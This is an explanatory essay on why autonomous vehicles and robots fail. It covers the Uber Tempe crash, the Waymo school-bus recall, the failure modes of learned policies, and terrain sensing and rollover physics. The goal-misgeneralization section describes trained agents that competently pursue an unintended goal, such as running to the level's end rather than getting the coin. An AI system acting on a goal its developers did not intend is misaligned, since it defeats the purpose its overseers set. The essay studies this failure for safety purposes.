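On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's driverless-car division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

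The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. To predict where she would go, the software used a system that gave each object a label and each label a typical goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known movement.

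| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
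| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first applied the label "bicycle". The car could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, even within the software's limits on braking, so a correct prediction at that point would probably have saved the woman's life.

After the software predicted that the paths would meet, other design choices delayed the braking. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that needed deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that changed faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

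After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan for a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have slowed to about 35 mph under that limit and to about 23 mph under the higher limit Uber adopted afterwards.

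Uber had the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

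The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the final six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's weak supervision and safety culture.

The situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained its operators for this, but the software's list of goals did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

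After the crash, Uber changed the software to consider that a pedestrian anywhere on the road might be crossing, to keep each object's history when its label changed, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The engineers knew the scenario when they made the changes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other behavior its rules don't cover.

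### The school-bus recall

An unchanged rule can also become harmful when another part of the software changes. Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and it deployed the release broadly in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the road while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

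Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator NHTSA. Waymo did not specify there whether engineers wrote the older features as explicit rules, but the features worked like a ranked rule. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The ranking had apparently been wrong before August as well, but it did little harm until the new predictions began to bring the two aims into conflict.

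On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of this behavior. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on October 30 a company committee decided on an urgent update. Waymo installed the update between November 5 and November 17. On December 10, it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions.

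Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in those five cases may not have had the updates yet, since Waymo was still installing them.

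That cannot explain the passings in January. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Five more in about eight weeks is roughly 0.6 a week, although holidays closed the schools for part of that time. The update probably removed one cause and left others.

One of the January cases had a different cause, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an undivided street in Austin. It sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car's rule worked as intended on that answer, so the car drove past the extended stop arms.

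Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Illegal passing is common in Austin, where the district now records a little over 7,000 cases a year, according to Ekbatani. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter a stopped bus, which the raw counts do not include.

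Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a review of the update in November 2026. The review covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Most of the incidents came after the update, but this may be less bad than it sounds, because only about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, compared with almost a year between the repair and the review. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

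### Can people foresee how rules will interact?

A common argument for written rules is that people can inspect them and predict how they will fail. The two cases support the claim about inspection fairly well. After the Tempe crash, Uber could identify and change the missing goal, the discarded history and the one-second delay. Waymo decided on its school-bus update less than six weeks after the first known case. But inspection requires access to the software, and outsiders may learn little. Waymo gave no cause in its notice about the flooded roads.

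The claim about prediction is weaker. Anyone can work out what one rule will do with a given input, but rules interact. A set of 15 rules contains 105 pairs, and a set of 200 contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. These counts overstate the problem, because most rules never matter at the same moment, and ranking the rules resolves conflicts that nobody has listed. But engineers may never have checked the behavior that the ranking produces, as with the car that passes 40 cm from a kneeling person.

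Even a complete review of the rules could have missed the school-bus fault, because the features for priority vehicles already existed and the change was in the software that supplied their inputs. A reviewer would have had to ask what every existing rule would do with the new predictions, which in practice means testing the whole system. A test with a stopped school bus might well have exposed the fault, and stopped school buses are common enough that someone could have thought of it. The same is true of people crossing away from a crosswalk. Both cases show that developers missed ordinary interactions among rules, but neither proves that such interactions are impossible to foresee. However, it is easier to see which test was needed after an accident.

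Robots that run the same software share its mistakes. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days, which would be hard to do with as many human drivers. Before the correction, any of those cars could have made the same mistake at a stopped bus.

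## Learned policies far from their training data

A rule-based controller may have no rule for an overturned trailer, but a trained network computes an output for any camera image through a long chain of multiplications and additions, even if its training data contained nothing similar. Training constrains the output only for inputs close to the training examples. For other inputs, the output depends on the shape the learned function happened to take, and researchers have found several patterns in the resulting errors.

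### Confident errors

A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, gives each class a score and converts the scores into percentages. People tend to read the highest percentage as the network's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a very common type of network, this percentage eventually rises as inputs get farther from the training data, although people might expect it to fall.

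These networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change along straight lines. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *α*. At some point *αx* enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. There, the gap between the highest score and any other score has the form

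*gap* = *mα* + *c*

where *m* is positive for almost any starting input. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*gap*</sup>). A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves away from everything in the training data.

A camera cannot produce an infinitely bright image, so the theorem does not directly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues also tested images within the normal range of brightness. They trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and birds. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds of object and still 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which every available answer was wrong.

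After the network was retrained to be unsure about images of random noise, its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and it classified ordinary photographs as accurately as before. But its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from a similar collection with a hundred other classes. The retraining worked on pictures that looked nothing like the training photographs, which is of limited use for a robot because an unforeseen object on a road usually looks much like other objects on roads.

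*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class to the network prevents the arbitrarily high confidence described in the theorem. Far enough from the data, the extra class outweighs the original ones. The guarantee covers very distant inputs, but not inputs such as a slightly unusual photograph.

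### Drift towards the average

Networks often behave more tamely than the theorem suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight collections of images and text and tested them on less and less familiar data, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The less familiar the data, the closer the predictions came to a single constant answer. It was roughly the best answer that a network could give without seeing the input at all:

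*f*\* = the value of *f* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here the *y*<sub>*i*</sub> are the *N* correct answers in the training data and *L* is the penalty for being wrong. If *L* is the squared error, *f*\* is the average of the training answers. For a classifier, *f*\* is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that training has tuned to familiar patterns. An unfamiliar input matches the weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. Each layer also adds constants that don't depend on the input, and these come to dominate the output as the signal shrinks.

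The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. The theorem applies to inputs multiplied until their numbers are enormous, while a sketch has ordinary brightness in an unfamiliar arrangement. Hein and colleagues also found some drift, with confidence falling from 95% to 80% on house numbers. The drift has exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know in general when it will occur.

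Whether the drift is safe depends on what the average answer happens to be. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for naming an object correctly, lost 4 for naming it wrongly, and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, choosing one without looking earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points it would earn for assigning an image to each class or for declining to answer. On noisy images, its predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, because declining was never the correct answer during training.

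A policy that imitates drivers may be more like the ordinary classifier. Suppose the car in the demonstrations travels at 10 metres per second 90% of the time and stands still for the rest. The average speed is 9 metres per second, and a policy that drifted towards it would keep going at nearly full speed whatever was in front of the car. This example extrapolates from Kang and colleagues' results, since they left imitation learning to future work. More recent evidence from robot arms is mixed. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that failing policies often produced successive plans that contradicted one another, but some failed while moving smoothly.

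### Small errors that add up

A robot's own small mistakes can also take it outside its training data. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can degrade performance in the worst case.

Suppose that a policy picks a wrong action with probability *ε* per step, as long as it stays in situations that the human driver visited. Over a drive of *T* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *Tε*. After a mistake the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every other step wrong too, which adds a cost of at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

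*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

where *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, *π* is the policy and *π*\* is the human driver.

With an error rate of 0.01 and a drive of 100 steps, mistakes can lead to as many as 100 extra bad steps. If each mistake led to only one bad step, the total would be *Tε*, which is 1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first number but only doubles the second. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in only ten seconds.

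The bound is pessimistic. A drive of 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 bad ones, so at this length the bound rules nothing out. Even if the first mistake always ruined the rest of the drive, the expected number of bad steps would be

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 37

Most mistakes are also less serious than that, because a car that is a few centimetres off centre can usually steer back. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which growth with the square of the length does occur.

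They also showed that developers can avoid this by measuring the error rate *ε* in the situations that the policy itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u* = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 5.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is meant to give a policy a low error rate in the situations it gets into when it drives. Developers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it drive. An expert then reviews the situations it got into and records what they would have done in each. The developers add these corrections to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. If the first policy tends to wander towards the verge, the second one has examples of how to get back from there. DAgger did better than earlier methods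 at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros., and textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still teach it.

DAgger has drawbacks that matter more for a two-ton vehicle than for a video game. Someone has to let an imperfect policy drive, or build a simulator good enough to stand in for the road. The expert has to judge the right steering for a car they are not controlling. The corrections cover only situations that came up during training, so if it never rained hard, they don't teach the policy how to handle floods. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia still counts compounding errors and distribution shift among the main things that undermine learned policies in use.

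### Accidental cues

A policy can match the demonstrations almost perfectly while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the policy may learn to brake when the light is on.

Training would not expose the mistake. Suppose that a one-minute recording contains 600 images, and that the driver brakes once, for 30 of them. The light comes on one image after the braking starts and goes off one image after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" then agrees with the driver in 598 of the 600 images. It fails only in the first image of braking and the first image after the braking ends. But when the policy drives the car, the light comes on only if the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on,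 so it never brakes.

Covering the dashboard would solve the problem, so in this case the policy does better with less information. De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in tests. When they printed the player's previous move in the corner of the screen in the video game Pong, the policy predicted the expert's recorded moves more accurately but played worse.

Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in a realistic video game. One policy received the car's recent path as well as the current image.

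| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse on every measure, so a developer who looked only at the recordings would have chosen the model that drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference in distance is large.

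De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then finding out which inputs it should use. Developers either let versions with different inputs hidden drive and compare the results, or ask an expert about situations where the versions disagree. This required far fewer expert queries than DAgger. DAgger can also help, because an expert who sees the car heading for a pedestrian will record "brake" for images in which the light is off.

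Researchers disagree about what to call this problem, and some attribute it to the feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs. The problem has kept recurring, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it. Some driving policies that receive the car's speed learn that a stopped car should stay stopped, because in the demonstrations it usually does. Others learn to repeat their previous action. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their movements to the camera's position and make little use of the instruction. Each form has so far needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another form.

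More data does not necessarily help. The same paper analyses a design in which copying one of the inputs solves the training problem exactly, so a larger dataset would lead to the same solution. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers found the same difficulty outside imitation, in three robot tasks where the software learned its reward function from people's preferences, even when it had many preferences to learn from. However, in *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), a method that plans ahead while it acts was much more robust to misleading inputs than ordinary imitation.

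### The wrong goal

A related weakness of reinforcement learning is that a policy may keep its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue something its developers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It defines goal misgeneralization as a case in which a policy trained to maximise a reward *R* earns little of that reward in a new environment, yet acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward *R*′.

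The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the policy still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had brought the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

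A success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a policy trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline policy got it in 55.5%, since the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The first policy's small advantage could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the policy pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reproduced the failure and reported that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere.

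However, developers have to know what to vary. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. The researchers had varied the line's position, but this could not reveal the ambiguity.

These examples are video games and show only that the failure is possible, but a ground robot could plausibly have the same fault. If every simulated delivery ended at the last house on the street, a delivery robot could learn to go to the last house instead of the correct address. It would still cross roads and avoid pedestrians well. Langosco and colleagues argue that this sort of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable robot can get further with a wrong goal. But a robot that still avoids pedestrians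 is safer than one that has lost that skill too.

### Training for breadth

If gaps in the training data cause these failures, an obvious response is to fill as many gaps as possible. In simulation, developers can do this by randomising the world. They vary friction, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors, the shape of the ground and the errors in its sensors, and they train one policy to do well on average across all of them:

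maximise the average of *R*(*π*, *ξ*) over *ξ* drawn from *P*

Here *R* is the total reward, *ξ* is one set of simulated conditions, and *P* is the range of conditions that the developers chose. A policy that can walk in thousands of slightly different simulations has a good chance of walking in the real world too. Training across *P* does not give the policy the same help with conditions outside that range, such as a floor that gives way.

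Legged robots are probably the clearest success of this method. They commonly use lidar or depth cameras to map the height of the ground ahead, and the map can be badly wrong. Tall grass and snow reflect the sensor's light, so the map shows their tops as firm ground even though the robot's foot will sink through. A policy that relied on the map alone would move the leg as if the foot were going to land sooner than it does, and the robot might fall.

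In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk with an unreliable map of the ground. They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation that received the exact shape and friction of the ground. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot would have, an unreliable height map and joint sensors. They deliberately corrupted the map in simulation, sometimes slightly and sometimes completely.

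The student had a memory of recent steps and a gate that controlled how much of the map's information reached the rest of the network. Using the map improved its imitation of the teacher when the feet kept meeting the ground where the map predicted, but relying on joint measurements worked better when they didn't. The student learned to do both, so the robot could plan its steps on stairs with the map and walk through snow without depending on it. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

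Later work has widened the training further. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), by Rudin and colleagues, trained separate experts for different kinds of terrain, merged them into one policy with DAgger, and kept training it on more varied ground, including scans of real places. The policy worked on a real four-legged robot.

This success has limits. Miki's robot handled misleading vision because the developers knew that vision could be misleading and simulated it. Its joint sensors also provided information about the ground, but only where it was already standing. Feeling its way was therefore sensible in deep grass, but would be a poor way to detect a cliff edge hidden by the grass. Walking is also relatively well suited to simulation, since the physics of legs and ground is easier to imitate than the behaviour of people on a street.

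### Large pretrained models

Vision-language-action models get their breadth from the images and text they are trained on before any robot data. This training should help in unfamiliar conditions, since Sinha and colleagues note that performance on unfamiliar data often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied datasets.

Learned policies can still fail when conditions differ modestly from their training data, at least on robot arms, where researchers have run most of the tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took simulated tabletop tasks that the best models had nearly mastered and changed seven things, including the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes could cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. The camera and the starting position mattered most. Changing the instruction made little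 difference, and further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored it. They apparently used the picture to identify which task they had practised.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two more recent models, with 0.9 and 3.6 billion adjustable numbers, on six tasks with real robot arms and on LIBERO-Plus. They describe many kinds of failure in unfamiliar conditions, even after the models were trained further on the task.

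These percentages don't carry over to driverless cars. A developer may train an arm on a few hundred demonstrations, while a fleet of cars records millions of miles, and a car has many safeguards that a laboratory arm lacks. But sensitivity to the camera's position could matter for ground robots, because developers often want to use one policy on several vehicles, and camera mountings shift on rough ground. Ignoring instructions could also matter, for example if a farmer tells a tractor to stay out of a wet corner that it has always ploughed.

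### The bollards in Austin

In August 2026, a passenger in one of Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, filmed the car driving through a row of bollards. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reports that the car was turning right at a large junction where bollards closed off the inside corner to protect pedestrians. It drove into the closed-off area, waited several seconds, and then drove out between two bollards, hitting them. Google Street View images show that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024.

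Reports differ on what happened in between. Carscoops reports that the car could not reverse out. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up and crept forward again before it drove through the plastic posts and continued on.

The cause is unknown. The car's repeated stops suggest that its software had detected the posts. But 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the video cannot show why the car then went ahead or whether a remote operator intervened. The decision could have come from a learned policy, for any of the reasons described above, or from a badly chosen rule or a person.

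Still, the case shows how a robot can reach an unusual situation on an ordinary street. Drivers pass the permanent bollards every day, but few end up behind them, so recordings of normal driving would contain very little about how to get out. Whatever caused the wrong turn, it probably put the car in a much less familiar position.

About four weeks earlier, Tesla's head of AI had told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Hitting plastic posts at low speed may not count as notable, but these posts marked off a space for pedestrians, and nothing in the video suggests that the car could tell whether hitting them was harmless.

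### Does breadth solve the problem?

Optimists see all these failures as gaps in training that will shrink. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels largely corrected an agent's wrong goal, and a robot trained with corrupted maps learned to walk through snow. A company that operates a fleet can add every strange event to the training data of all its cars, whereas people learn from one another's accidents much less efficiently. If this continues, learned robots will meet fewer situations they cannot handle, and it may not matter much that nobody can explain the remaining failures.

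The main objection is that broader training data removes the failures that developers know about or happen to record. The remaining failures are rarer and tend to involve combinations nobody thought to vary, such as colour and shape in the maze. They also come with less warning. An owner soon learns to keep a robot off wet fields if it struggles on all of them, but will reasonably send it into the last of 1,000 if it has coped with the other 999. More data of the same kind may also never remove some shortcuts, such as copying an input.

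Broader training probably reduces the number of failures, but the remaining ones are probably harder to foresee. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, at least in games and in walking. The second is mostly an argument so far, and none of these studies measured how well developers could predict the remaining failures. Written rules are not an especially good standard of comparison either, given that Uber's engineers failed to provide for a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

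The difference between rule-based and learned systems may be larger after a failure than before it. Uber's engineers could find the missing goal in the software and add it. Developers who find that a network has failed behind a row of bollards can add recordings of bollards and retrain it, but they cannot see directly which cue it had relied on. Retraining also changes the numbers that control the rest of its driving, so they have to check that the rest has not got worse.

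## Why rough terrain is hard to sense and predict

The effect of a steering or braking command depends on the ground, so a robot can choose a sensible action and still end up in the wrong place. Developers can mostly assume the result on dry asphalt, but on rough terrain the same braking command may stop a vehicle in 12 metres on one surface and 30 metres on another, and the two surfaces may look alike.

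Cameras and lidar record the shape and colour of a surface but do not directly measure how well tyres will grip it, how far wheels will sink or what lies underneath. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's underground robots assessed the ground mainly by its shape, and Thakker and colleagues report that mud and water immobilised some of them, with wheeled robots getting stuck and legged ones falling. A flat puddle can pass every test of shape because it has no slope to tip a robot over and no raised obstacle for the robot to hit.

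Legged robots' feet can slip on ice, sink into sand or snow, or get tangled in plants, according to *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots*, an article from DSIAC, a US defence information centre. When a foot sinks, the joint measurements become misleading, and the controller may overcorrect and make the robot fall.

Plants can also hide obstacles, such as a tree or a ditch behind tall grass that a robot could otherwise push through. Lidar can help a little because solid objects reflect more of its light than thin stalks do, so a brighter reflection can reveal a trunk among the grass. DSIAC warns that this method may miss a barbed-wire fence.

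### Slip and sinkage

Terramechanics is the study of how vehicles and soil affect each other. One of its basic quantities is slip, the difference between how far a wheel turns and how far the vehicle moves:

*s* = 1 − *v* / (*ωr*)

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *ω* is how fast the wheel rotates and *r* is its radius. If the wheel's rim moves at 2 metres per second and the vehicle at 1.5, the slip is 25%. At 100% the wheel spins without moving the vehicle forward. A driven wheel on soil needs some slip to produce any thrust, but beyond a certain point, more spinning mostly digs the wheel into the soil.

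Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability*, measured how far two robots' movements departed from their commands on asphalt, grass, gravel, sand, mud and ice. Both robots steer by turning the wheels on one side faster than those on the other, so they slip whenever they turn. The researchers sent the robots 1,890 random commands and held each for six seconds.

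On ice, the larger, 470 kg robot reached at most about 2.5 metres per second, half its advertised top speed, within the six seconds. It also slid sideways at up to 2 metres per second. But its wheels reached the full range of commanded speeds, so anyone looking only at the wheel sensors would have thought the robot was driving normally.

The larger robot slipped by surprisingly similar amounts on asphalt, grass, gravel and sand, so a label such as "grass" may be a poor guide to how difficult the ground is for a particular vehicle. When the smaller robot turned in mud after three days of rain, dirt piled up beside its wheels and almost stalled the motors.

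Sinkage is harder to predict from a picture. Mieczysław Bekker, an engineer who helped found terramechanics in the 1950s, related it to pressure with the formula

*p* = (*k*<sub>*c*</sub> / *b* + *k*<sub>*φ*</sub>) *z*<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the pressure under the wheel, *z* is how deep it sinks and *b* is the width of the contact area. The other three numbers describe the soil, and engineers find them by pressing plates into it. If *n* is 1, doubling the pressure doubles the depth. If *n* is 0.5, which is roughly right for some soft clays, doubling the pressure makes the wheel sink four times as deep. A sprayer could therefore cross a field easily with an empty tank and get stuck there with a full one.

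The soil values also change with moisture, and a camera does not measure them, so a safety monitor can use soil formulas like this one only if it has some way to estimate them. Snow is especially difficult. Samson and colleagues describe an earlier deployment in which a robot sank into deep snow, which limited how sharply it could turn. A robot that turns too sharply in such snow can dig itself in and need a person to free it.

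### Stopping distance

The stopping distance depends on grip, which engineers express as a coefficient of friction, *μ*. If the tyres use all the available grip on firm, level ground, the deceleration is *μg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s², and the formula used earlier for the weeding rover becomes

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with a half-second delay before it brakes covers 5 metres during the delay. With *μ* = 0.7, a reasonable value for dry, firm ground, braking takes another 7 metres, for a total of about 12. With *μ* = 0.2, which is closer to packed snow or wet clay, braking takes over 25 metres, for a total of about 30.5.

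When grip is poor, a downhill slope greatly increases braking distance. On a 10-degree descent with *μ* = 0.2, counteracting gravity takes up most of the grip, and the braking distance grows to almost 220 metres. On a descent of a little over 11 degrees, the vehicle cannot stop at all. On loose ground such as deep sand, however, the wheels can plough in and stop the vehicle sooner than the formula predicts.

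A robot can estimate the friction coefficient *μ* by braking and measuring how quickly it slows down. But this gives *μ* for the ground the robot is already on, and it needs the value for the ground ahead.

### Ditches

A robot also has to detect a hazard while it still has room to stop, and ditches are particularly hard to detect early. Suppose a sensor is mounted 2 metres above level ground. A rock 1 metre high and 30 metres away spans about 1.9 degrees of its view. A ditch 1 metre wide at the same distance spans about 0.12 degrees, because the sensor looks across the gap at a very shallow angle. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would hit the rock with nine or ten beams and could easily miss the ditch.

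For a sensor at height *h*, a rock of height *H* and a ditch of width *w*, both at a distance *R*, the angles in radians are approximately

rock: *H* / *R*  ditch: *hw* / *R*²

Halving the distance doubles the angle the rock spans and quadruples the angle the ditch spans. At 15 metres the ditch spans almost half a degree, and two lidar beams would probably hit it. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could still stop in time on dry ground, but on the slippery surface it would have had to start reacting 15 metres earlier.

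Even a beam that enters the ditch gives little information about its depth. From 30 metres away, the lowest line of sight that clears the near edge hits the far wall only 7 cm below the rim, so a rut 10 cm deep and a trench 3 metres deep look the same.

For this reason, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rule of treating hidden hollows as impassable is sensible. But it can produce false alarms, because the ground behind a bush or just beyond a hilltop also returns no lidar points.

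### Rollover

A vehicle that turns too sharply may tip over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 5.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration for its test vehicle, an off-road buggy weighing just under a ton. In a steady turn, the sideways acceleration is *v*² / *r*, where *v* is the vehicle's speed and *r* is the radius of the turn. On level ground, the buggy could therefore take a turn with a 20-metre radius at up to 10 metres per second.

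If the ground slopes down towards the outside of the turn, gravity also pulls the buggy outwards. On a slope with angle *β*, the limit becomes

*a*<sub>max</sub> = 5.0 cos *β* − *g* sin *β*

A 10-degree slope lowers the limit to 3.2 m/s². By this formula, the buggy would be about to tip over on a 27-degree slope even while standing still. A slope in the other direction, like the banking on a racetrack, raises the limit.

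The buggy can also slide before it tips. The friction coefficient at the test site was about 0.4, which gives these speeds for the same 20-metre turn:

| Outward slope | Tips above | Slides above |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 10° | 8.0 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
| 20° | 5.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

The calculation, which assumes smooth ground, shows that the buggy would slide before it rolled over on every slope. It could still roll over at this site if a wheel hit a bank at speed or if the ground tilted quickly from one side to the other.

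Many planners use a safety rule that rejects any path on which the predicted sideways acceleration exceeds the tipping limit. Baxter and colleagues showed that this rule never takes effect in a steady-speed turn if the model represents the ground as locally flat and the tyres would slide before the vehicle tipped. The predicted acceleration then cannot reach the limit, however rough the ground is.

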